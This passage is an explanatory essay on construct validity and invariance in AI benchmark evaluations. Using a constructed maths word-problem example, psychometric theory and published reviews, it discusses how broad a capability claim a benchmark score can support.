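# Construct invariance in AI capability evaluations: how broad a claim a benchmark can support

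## What a benchmark score records and what is inferred from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run their models on benchmarks and publish the scores. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text in reply to text. Researchers, buyers and regulators use the scores to judge what the models can do. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act also refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

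Most people who read benchmark scores want to know whether a model can reason, write sound code, or give safe medical advice. They have to infer this from a count of right answers. The inference is sound only if, among other things, construct invariance holds, which means that a score reflects the same capability, to the same degree, when conditions irrelevant to that capability change.

### A constructed example

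A hypothetical benchmark contains 400 maths word problems. A typical problem gives the number of crates a shopkeeper sells each day and the price per crate, and asks for her weekly income. Each problem is an item, meaning a single question or task in a benchmark. Each item has one wording, in English. The evaluator sends every item to the model once, with the same short instruction to work through the problem and put the final number alone on the last line. A program compares that line with an answer key and accepts only an exact match. The model gets 344 of the 400 items right, or 86%.

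In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, with short free answers scored by exact match. They reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, and 81.3% of them used exact matching at least in part. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, each question in practice gets one hand-designed phrasing, and all the phrasings come from the same people or production process, so the items are similar in style.

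A published result of this sort often combines a measurement, an evaluation and a claim, which Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish. The measurement is the number and how the evaluator got it: 344 of 400 right, with those wordings, that instruction, that scoring program and one attempt each. The evaluation interprets the number in its context, here that the model is good at school word problems. The claim is whatever someone goes on to assert or decide, here that the model can reason mathematically. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The evaluation is that the system is proficient in competition-level algebra, and the claim is that it has human-level mathematical reasoning. A reader can accept both the measurement and the evaluation but reject the claim.

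Even the 86% itself is ambiguous, because it can estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for which questions happened to be included. If the 400 items are a random sample of such problems, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points and a 95% interval for generalized accuracy of roughly 83% to 89%. The interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower, and has zero width if the model gives identical answers on every run. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing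 significantly in generalized accuracy. Readers usually have to guess which accuracy is meant, since only 16.0% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Criteria and constructs

Using a benchmark score to estimate a model's accuracy on more problems of the same sort is a modest inference. The claim that the model "can reason mathematically" is about an ability, which is a different kind of thing from accuracy on those problems.

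A criterion is a directly measurable outcome, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular algebra textbook. A construct is an attribute, such as mathematical reasoning, that people cannot observe directly and instead infer from performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats every capability of a language model as a construct, and gives a person's height as an example of a quantity that is not one.

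The term "construct" comes from psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct is given content by a set of statements that people with the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some stated probability. For the word problems, one such statement might be that a model that can reason mathematically will usually change its answer correctly when the price of a crate changes.

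Cronbach and Meehl also give an example of when a claim about test scores needs further evidence. Suppose that scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. To claim that the scores predict sweating, a researcher only needs to describe the sample and the experiment. But to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the researcher needs further studies to rule out other explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case the result should be different when the threat is to the students' money.

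The same is true of the 86% score. Little theory is needed to use it as a forecast of the model's accuracy on another batch of problems from the same writers. If it is used as evidence of mathematical reasoning, there are other possible explanations to consider. The model may have seen the problems and their solutions in training, or it may choose the arithmetic operation from cue words such as "each" and "left".

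### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A tester can estimate it by giving the same test twice, giving two versions built to be equivalent, or checking how well the items within one test agree.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score. Salaudeen and colleagues take a definition to this effect from the joint testing standards of three American professional bodies. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Whether the 400-problem benchmark is valid therefore depends on how its score is interpreted or used. With some supporting evidence, the score could be a valid basis for choosing a model to check homework of the same type, but a poor basis for claiming that the model can reason.

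*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) argues that validity is not a property of the test itself, because scores depend on who is responding and in what setting, as well as on the items. If a class of twelve-year-olds who have never seen the 400 problems gets a high score, that is fair evidence that the children can work out what to multiply by what. A language model's training text may include the problems with their solutions, so the same interpretation of the same score needs a separate defence, even though the test is unchanged. This view of validity is the usual one among testing professionals, although some theorists dispute it.

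Many benchmark papers do not defend the inference from score to capability. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence for construct validity, meaning evidence that the score bears on the capability they set out to measure. The standard for evidence was low, since the count included papers whose authors suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

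### How a score can miss its construct

Messick named two major threats to construct validity, and both are present in the word problems.

Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover parts of the capability that its users say it measures. All 400 items are short story problems with a single number as the answer. None requires the model to write a proof, find the flaw in someone else's argument, or recognise that the given facts don't settle the question. Most people would count those as mathematical reasoning, but a model could fail at all of them and still score 86%. Coverage can also be too narrow within the items themselves. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from its problems would not predict performance on larger numbers.

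Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores caused by something other than the capability in question. In the example, the scoring program accepts only a bare number on the last line. Suppose that for 20 of the 56 items marked wrong, the model solved the problem correctly but included the unit, writing "240 dollars" instead of "240". A program that accepted units would have marked 364 answers right, or 91%. This is an example of what Messick called irrelevant difficulty, which he illustrated with a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. He also described irrelevant easiness, as when a reading test uses a passage that some candidates already know well. A word problem that the model has seen in training is a similar case. Both can affect the same test, and their effects may not cancel out.

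What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. If the model's answers will go into an accounting program that accepts only bare numbers, a model that writes "240 dollars" has failed at the job, and the strict scoring is right for that purpose. Messick made the same point about reading skill, which belongs in the score when the performance being predicted requires reading. He also warned that the boundary between relevant and irrelevant skills is contentious for broad constructs. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas could seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the American mathematics teachers' council had made it part of what it called "mathematical power".

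### Invariance across conditions and across test-takers

Anyone who infers a claim about reasoning from the 86% assumes that many details of the test do not matter. The shopkeeper could have sold boxes, for example, or the answers could have been multiple choice. Assuming that such a change would not affect what the score lets one conclude about the capability is an invariance assumption. These assumptions come in two forms.

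One kind of invariance is across conditions, where the model stays the same and the circumstances of the test change. The evaluator might reword the items, put an unrelated paragraph before them, or swap the harness, the software around the model during a test (prompts, tools, memory handling and answer extraction). If the score reflects mathematical reasoning, it should stay about the same. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) observes that most evaluations present isolated prompts and that researchers rarely test directly whether surrounding text matters. In its experiments, even minimal context that should have carried no information changed the behaviour of every model tested. These results show that invariance across conditions can fail, but the experiments concerned stereotypes, so they don't provide an estimate of how far a maths score would move.

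The other is invariance across test-takers, where the test stays the same and the kind of test-taker changes. Suppose two models reason equally well, but the developer of one has trained it to finish with a bare number, while the other usually ends with a full sentence. The strict program will rank the first model higher, and a reader who attributes the gap to reasoning will be wrong. Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same score distribution whichever group they belong to. William Meredith later formalised this condition. The groups might be two families of models, or models and humans.

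Some methodologists would not call stability across conditions "invariance". *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) treats stability across synonymous prompts as a form of reliability, by analogy with parallel forms of an exam. For Lin, measurement invariance does not apply to a study of a single model, but it may become necessary when a researcher compares scores from several models, several versions of one model, or systematically varied populations of prompts. The last case blurs the distinction, because sets of prompts can then serve as the groups being compared. Here, "construct invariance" covers both stability across conditions and measurement invariance across groups, since a claim such as "this model reasons better than that one, however you phrase the problems" depends on both.

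Equal scores are evidence of construct invariance but do not prove it. A model that had memorised the 400 problems in both English and French would score the same in each language, but both scores would reflect memory.

### Why repeating the test is not enough

Suppose the evaluator now removes all randomness from the model's output and runs the benchmark a hundred times. Every run gives the same 344 right answers and the same 56 wrong ones, so reliability is perfect by the test-retest standard.

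The hundred runs fix none of the problems described above. The benchmark still contains no proofs, and the program still marks "240 dollars" wrong every time. If the answer key has errors, the program marks the same correct answers wrong on every run. Messick called the contamination "excess reliable variance". It counts as reliable because an error that recurs identically does not lower reliability. The runs also cannot distinguish a model that reasons from one that recites if both produce the same answers.

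Lin cites 2024 work by Shapira and colleagues on tests of whether a model can track another person's false beliefs. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 97.5% on a scenario in which someone places an object *in* a box, but 0% when the object was placed *on* the box. Lin takes this as a sign that the model relied on superficial cues. Rerunning only the first version would not have revealed the gap.

Cronbach and Meehl noted that high stability can be evidence for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory of the construct. If we deleted a fact that the solver needs from each of the word problems, such as the price of a crate, a model that reasons should stop giving the old answers. If a model still gave the answer in the key for 344 of the 400, its stable score would be strong evidence that it had memorised the answers.

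The hundred identical runs do establish the narrower claim that this model, under this protocol, gets these 344 problems right, and that the 86% was not a fluke of a single run. Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding such results, because a score that is inadequate as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim.

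## Choosing how broad a claim to make

In the constructed example, a model answered 344 of 400 word problems correctly. Someone reporting this result could claim only that count, or something as broad as "the model can reason". The broader the claim, the more details of the test they treat as irrelevant.

### Six claims from one score

The table puts six possible claims in order, from narrow to broad, with the invariance assumption that each one adds.

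| Claim about the model | What the claim newly assumes does not matter |
|---|---|
| It answers 86% of these 400 items correctly under this protocol | The date of the test |
| It would answer about 86% of new items correctly if the same writers followed the same rules | Which items the writers happened to produce |
| It would do as well on the same problems in other words or answer formats | The phrasing, and the form in which the answer has to appear |
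| It is good at school mathematics | The topic and type of exercise, such as geometry or graphs in place of a shopkeeper's income |
| It can reason mathematically | Whether the task looks like a school exercise at all, or asks for a proof or the flaw in an argument |
| It can reason | The subject, such as law or medicine in place of mathematics |

The narrowest claim needs only an accurate record and an accurate answer key if it is written in the past tense. Writing it in the present tense also assumes that next month's result would be about the same, which may be false if the developer updates the model without changing its name.

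Even a claim about new items of the same kind can be badly wrong if the model saw the benchmark's items in training. Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, and that contamination is the likely reason. A claim that extends to other formats can also be wrong, as with the correct answers that the scoring program rejected for including the word "dollars".

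"School mathematics" can be a criterion if the person making the claim defines it as accuracy on the exercises in a named syllabus. "Mathematical reasoning" is a construct, and a claim about it assumes that whatever produced the right answers on the benchmark would also work on very different tasks.

The order is only rough, because extending the result to new items and extending it to new wordings require different assumptions. A model that had memorised the 400 problems might cope with light rewording and still fail on new problems. But anyone who claims that the model can reason is usually making every assumption in the table.

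### Criterion or construct, direct or indirect

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a procedure for working out what evidence a claim needs. The claimant asks whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, and whether the benchmark measured that property or a different one. If it measured a different one, the claimant also asks whether the measurement supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct.

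The claim about new problems from the same writers is about a criterion, accuracy on such problems, and the benchmark measured that same property. The most important checks are therefore whether the items cover the range of problems in the claim (content validity) and whether the result holds in the settings where people will rely on it (external validity). Salaudeen and colleagues require both checks for every other kind of claim too.

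Suppose a publisher wants to know how the model will do on the exercises in its algebra textbook. This is also a criterion, but the benchmark did not measure it. The publisher could test criterion validity by collecting both scores for several models and checking whether the word-problem score predicts the textbook score. If nobody has the textbook scores, the publisher might argue that success on the word problems shows mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning brings success in algebra. Both claims need support. Running the model on the textbook exercises would be simpler, and Salaudeen and colleagues agree that it is best to measure the object of a claim directly where possible.

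A claim about mathematical reasoning itself needs evidence that the score measures that construct. Salaudeen and colleagues divide this into three parts. Structural validity means the parts of the test relate to each other as expected from the construct's structure. Convergent validity means the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, such as experts' assessments. Discriminant validity means the score does not merely track something else, such as memorisation or verbal fluency. All three depend on a nomological network, which maps how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable things. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research has no explicit network of this kind.

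Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims about the system in their Olympiad example: that it will also answer textbook linear algebra questions accurately, and that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. They find the textbook claim reasonable because, they say, Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. They find the claim about expert reasoning much weaker. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores provide little evidence of those.

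The premise about linear algebra is doubtful, since the Olympiad's organisers aim for problems that need only school mathematics. But anyone can check the textbook claim by giving the system the textbook questions and counting the right answers. No comparable test would settle the claim about expert reasoning.

### Rival descriptions of the same results

Making a benchmark larger might not settle which claim is right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a problem about induction that shows why, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies it to AI evaluation.

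Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue". An emerald is grue if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. The two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date, and we cannot tell from the observations which hypothesis to extend to these new cases.

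Ordinary descriptions of a benchmark cause the same trouble as words like "grue". Reynolds gives the example of a test of legal questions. A high score might show general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a text that the examiner supplies, or recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions could fit the scored items perfectly, but they imply different performance when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires looking up current law, comparing sources and citing them.

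The model's success on the 400 word problems can also be described in different ways. The model may reason mathematically, it may be able to solve short stories in which every number is needed for the answer, or it may match each story to a familiar type and apply the arithmetic for that type. Suppose the evaluator commissions 3,600 more problems from the same writers and the model again gets 86% right. The 95% interval for its accuracy on such problems shrinks from about 83–89% to about 85–87%. But the evaluator is no closer to knowing which description is correct, because all of them predict success on the new problems.

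To tell the descriptions apart, the evaluator needs a problem on which they predict different results. The evaluator could add a fact to the shopkeeper's story that doesn't affect her income, such as the number of crates her rival sells. A model that reasons should ignore this number, while a model that relies on every number being needed will probably try to use it.

Reynolds lists four common sources of support for extending a result. Evaluators can sample directly from the cases they care about, vary features that they suspect of changing the result, or use background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter. They can also repeat the study at a new level, for example with another family of item templates, another line of models or a later period. Adding more items of the same kind supports extending the result only to other items of that kind.

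Goodman answered that we should prefer descriptions with a record of success in past predictions, which he called entrenchment. Reynolds does not treat entrenchment as sufficient, and it might mislead when applied to benchmarks. Teachers have long used scores on word problems to predict how children will cope with the next year's course, so "mathematical reasoning" has a long record with children. It has only a short record with language models, and relying on the children's record instead assumes that the test works the same way for both.

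### The case against general benchmarks

Modern AI benchmarks descend from a way of organising research that took hold in speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s. Competitors trained their systems on the same public data, and a referee scored them all on the same task. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) accept this approach for those early tasks because they were narrow and people wanted computers to do them, but object to its later extension to general abilities.

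One of their cases is ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs with 20 times as many categories as the popular benchmarks before it. One of its creators later called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". Another case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can support claims this broad, because every dataset is finite and reflects the choices and circumstances of the people who made it. They also say that if these benchmarks represented general abilities, the designers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of those abilities, but the designers mostly used what was easily available. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to show everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads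 outside.

The point about finiteness is weaker than it sounds. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people also has a finite sample, but can still make a fair estimate for a whole country because the pollster has a known population and a rule for drawing people from it. The point about task selection is stronger, because nobody has a list of everything that "language understanding" includes, or a rule for sampling from it. A larger dataset is therefore not necessarily more representative. Raji and colleagues object to presenting such benchmarks as general, though they do not deny that the benchmarks are useful.

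Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) apply the criticism to language models in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*. They argue that success on a task is evidence of a capability only if the task requires that capability. An answer key, for example, would score 100% on an exam, but no one thinks it has a scholar's intelligence. They add that it may be impossible to prove that a task requires a particular capability.

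Saxon and colleagues also argue that general scores are of little use to people who build products. Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that was against its policy because its chatbot had promised it to a customer. They presume that the chatbot ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and note that GPT-3.5 had scored near the state of the art on a large set of general benchmarks. They doubt that any general score would have predicted the failure. The airline could have tested for it directly by writing down its policy as rules and having another model play difficult customers who try to get round them. Saxon and colleagues would give up general metrics altogether for decisions about deployment. They want tests that stay within limits set by experts in the field, generate fresh cases each time, and are easy for users to run with their own models and rules.

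### The case for broad claims

Saxon and colleagues concede that general benchmarks answer a legitimate need. People use language models for so many tasks that they naturally want a description of what a model can do in general. The need is greatest for those who cannot list the tasks in advance. A company that buys a model for 10,000 employees does not know what they will ask of it next month. A regulator deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards must consider uses that no one has tried yet. An accurate report that the model solves 86% of a set of word problems would barely help either of them.

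Narrow tests have this difficulty too. An airline that tests its chatbot against every line of its refund policy still learns little about how the chatbot will respond when a customer raises something the policy doesn't cover.

A broad construct may be worth having if it predicts performance on other tasks. If models with higher scores on reasoning tests also did better on many tasks outside those tests, a buyer could use the scores without first settling what reasoning is. Salaudeen and colleagues adopt a similar view from the testing theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen. If Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts accuracy in college linear algebra, it can be valid for that use even while theorists dispute whether it measures mathematical reasoning or pattern recognition.

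There is some evidence that benchmark results predict performance beyond the benchmark itself. Salaudeen and colleagues note that changes to a model's design or training that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to raise performance on new tasks too, but that benchmark performance does not always translate into reliable performance in real use.

Even where the prediction holds, it shows only that, among the models tested so far, those that scored higher also tended to do better on certain other tasks. The pattern might not hold for a new model whose developer trained it heavily on problems like those in the test. Accurately predicting a model's algebra scores also would not establish that it reasons as a mathematician does.

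How broad a claim to make therefore depends on the decision it will inform. A service that checks homework needs to know how well the model handles new problems of the same type in pupils' own words, but it doesn't need to claim anything about reasoning. The company with 10,000 employees needs a broader claim, and should ask for evidence that the scores predict performance on tasks like its own. Salaudeen and colleagues advise the people involved to agree in advance how much risk they will accept, and to demand more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. For example, they would want much stricter proof that a model can reason if it will be used for medical triage than if it will be used for puzzle games.

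### What benchmark papers offer in support

The review by Bean and colleagues gives an idea of how much of this evidence benchmark papers contain. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences by keyword, which left 2,189. A language model and then people screened these, leaving 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded these papers on 21 questions. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a mean of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the percentages are approximate.

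| What the papers contained | Share of the 445 | Claim it helps to support |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of items from a defined space of tasks, at least in part | 17.1% | Accuracy on new items of the same kind |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | Performance in actual use |
| Comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% | Comparison of the model with people |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% | Possession of a construct such as reasoning |
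| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | Any claim about a construct |

Most of the benchmarks define what they measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of cases, the definition described the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities, so one overall score can hide which of them a model lacks. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

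Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
- Measure that phenomenon and nothing else, for example by testing separately whether models can produce the required answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole space of tasks.
- Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
- Check for contamination and keep some items private.
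- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

When experts disagree about a concept, Bean and colleagues suggest at least stating what it is not, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K. They would have liked an assessment of how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning each contribute to its difficulty, which its creators attributed to a combination of the two. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity where the interpretation is extended from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

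### Two published claims

GPQA is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the question's field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% after spending more than half an hour each on average with access to the web. Guessing would give 25%.

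Developers have given different descriptions of what GPQA measures. When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it reported results for "graduate-level reasoning (GPQA)" and "undergraduate-level knowledge (MMLU)". MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. In a technical document about the same model, Anthropic instead listed GPQA under "graduate level science knowledge" and MMLU under "general reasoning". The same scores fit both descriptions, which is an example of Goodman's problem. A hard science question usually takes some knowledge and some reasoning, and the percentage of right answers does not show how much of each the model had.

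Salaudeen and colleagues consider three claims someone might base on GPQA. The narrowest is that AI systems can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. Experts wrote the questions and outscored non-experts on them, which supports this claim, though the questions may leave out some topics. A broader claim is that AI systems can accurately answer specialised scientific questions in general, not only multiple-choice ones. For this claim, Salaudeen and colleagues would want evidence that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams, which the GPQA paper did not offer. The broadest claim is that AI systems have general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialisms. The researchers find it unclear whether GPQA measures scientific reasoning or knowledge of the field and memorisation. Giving the non-experts web access was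 one attempt to separate the two, but the time limit may have made the test harder for people in ways unrelated to reasoning.

Rising scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, have not settled how broad a claim it can support. GPT-4 got 39% when the benchmark came out. The evaluation company Vals AI lists a top score of 95.45% on its results page, *GPQA Diamond*, updated in September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum, but it still says the questions "require deep reasoning".

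The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set much tighter limits on a claim in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models. The best open model tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks on a computer network, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI reported a gap of four to seven months and said that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

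AISI also warned that the result does not predict whether future open models will match the most recent jumps by closed ones. The claim is still about a construct, cyber capability, and it has weak points. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and when a model stalled partway through an attack, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. But AISI wanted to inform a decision about cyber defence by showing how long defenders have to prepare, and that did not require a claim about open models in general.

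Readers can easily miss a limit on a claim's scope. Semafor's headline *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) leaves out the restriction to cyber, although it appears in the article's first sentence.

### Ranks and ratios

"Model A is twice as capable as model B" is a stronger claim than "model A ranks higher than model B" because it also specifies the size of the gap. If A gets 344 of the 400 word problems right and B gets 172, A's score of 86% is twice B's 43%. Adding 200 easy problems that both models solve changes the scores to 91% and 62%, so A's score is only about one and a half times B's. A still ranks higher, but the ratio depends on how many easy problems the benchmark includes. Claiming "twice as capable" would require a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability, and a count of right answers does not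 provide one.

A claim that ranks two models can be very broad even if it doesn't specify the size of the gap between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes that model as "not more capable overall" than the company's Claude Fable 5. "Overall" covers every kind of task. If each model is better at some tasks, their order depends on how much weight the evaluator gives each task.

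## Defining the capability and what should not change it

When someone calls a colleague a sharp reasoner, we expect her to solve maths problems, follow a complicated legal case and probably have a good memory too. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people expect the same of a language model when they read that it can reason. A model that answers 344 of 400 word problems correctly may meet some of these expectations and not others. Anyone who claims it can reason mathematically has to say what "reason" covers. Without that definition, nobody can work out which changes to the test should not affect the score.

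### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists had trouble defining words like "intelligence" and "anxiety" long before language models existed, and they still disagree about what gives such words their meaning.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of statements that relate it to other constructs and to observable things. ("Nomological" means "lawful"; see Trochim, *The Nomological Network*.) A small network for mathematical reasoning might include the statements that models with more of it solve a larger share of unfamiliar word problems, ignore irrelevant numbers more often, and find more of the flaws in faulty proofs. No single statement defines the construct. A researcher tests the statements together, and if they hold, the results support both the network and the interpretation of the score as a measure of reasoning.

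Messick, and later the testing theorist Michael Kane, started from how people use a score and argued that evidence has to support every step from the score to the claim or decision. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt this approach to machine learning. The researcher states the inference, lists the conditions under which it would hold, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. Following Kane, they compare the argument to a bridge, which may fail if a single span does. A publisher that wants to use our model to mark homework would need evidence for the step from the 400 problems to other problems of the same kind, and for the step from those to homework as pupils write it. The last step, from accuracy to the decision, depends on how much harm a wrong mark does.

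Freiesleben and Zezulka try the procedure on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. When other researchers rebuilt the collection by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet scores as evidence of which models classify images better, but are much more cautious about using them to estimate how often a model will be wrong on other images.

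Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. For the word problems to measure mathematical reasoning in this sense, models would have to have this attribute, and differences in it would have to cause the differences in score. A strong correlation between the scores and other signs of reasoning would not be enough.

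The three accounts often lead to the same conclusion. If a model has memorised the 400 problems, Borsboom and his colleagues can object that memory rather than reasoning produced the answers. Cronbach and Meehl can object that the model will do badly on unfamiliar problems, which contradicts the network. Kane can object that the inference from old problems to new ones has no support.

A family of models could have scores that fit every prediction in the network, yet researchers who looked inside the models might find hundreds of unrelated tricks, with nothing in common that anyone would call reasoning. The network account would still let us say that these models reason, but the causal account would not. A publisher looking for a model to mark homework might not care either way, as long as the tricks kept working.

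### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben thinks that the network account suits language models best. He objects to the causal account because nobody has good evidence that a model contains anything like reasoning as an internal attribute. Defenders of the causal account could appeal to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour, but researchers have so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as facts about Paris or adding numbers. Defenders could also stop attributing capabilities to models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

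Freiesleben objects that the argument account offers little help in saying what reasoning is. It explains how to defend a conclusion once we know what the conclusion means. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network underneath them, so the disagreement is partly about what to do first. Freiesleben expects the argument account to become more useful once researchers have settled what they are measuring and turn to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

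For the network, Freiesleben borrows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which arranges them on three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or planning a multi-step search. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed and long-term retrieval. The top level is a general factor, *g*, which psychologists introduced because people who do well in one of these areas tend to do well in the others. A person's reasoning score is a weighted average of their scores on the reasoning tasks. In Freiesleben's example, it should also rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence, and researchers can check both predictions with the convergent and discriminant tests mentioned earlier.

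If we adopt this theory, the 400 word problems cannot measure reasoning by themselves, however well written they are, because they cover only one task or perhaps a few closely related ones. An evaluator would also need benchmarks for sequences, syllogisms and planning, and would have to check that each benchmark measures its own task before combining them.

This theory may not apply to language models, because it describes human abilities and its correlations come from testing people. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, which limits how well they reason, but a language model receives the whole problem as text. Its developer may also have trained it on an enormous amount of mathematics and very little of something else. Its abilities therefore need not correlate as human abilities do. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models score extremely high on reasoning and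 very low on working memory, contrary to the theory's prediction.

Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may differ from the human one. He would still start from the human theory, because strong evidence supports it and readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend. When results conflict with the network, the results alone do not settle whether the benchmark or the theory is at fault. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still new.

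His point about readers is a good reason to test whether the human pattern holds in models, but a weaker reason to blame the benchmark when it doesn't. If evaluators kept revising their benchmarks until the scores matched the human theory, the match would no longer be evidence that the theory applies to models. They would need to say in advance which results would count against the network. Changing the network also changes the construct. If "reasoning" no longer includes the link to working memory, the word refers to a different attribute, and some of a reader's usual expectations about it will be wrong.

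Borsboom has also objected that few psychological terms, if any, have a network rich enough to pick out one construct unambiguously. Freiesleben answers that this may be a limit of psychological practice, since psychologists can rarely test the same people on many different constructs, while an evaluator can easily run one model on many more benchmarks. That makes networks easier to test, but someone still has to propose them, and psychology has few to borrow. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

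### Deciding what belongs to the capability

Even without a full network, an evaluator can write a definition precise enough to test. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that designers first state which systems the benchmark will test, who will use the results and how, and then define the capability to suit that use. Without a clear use, designers tend to choose what is convenient or customary. Liu and colleagues found that poorly defined capabilities were a common problem in the three well-known language benchmarks they examined.

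Such a definition also divides the conditions of the test into those that belong to the capability and those that should not matter.

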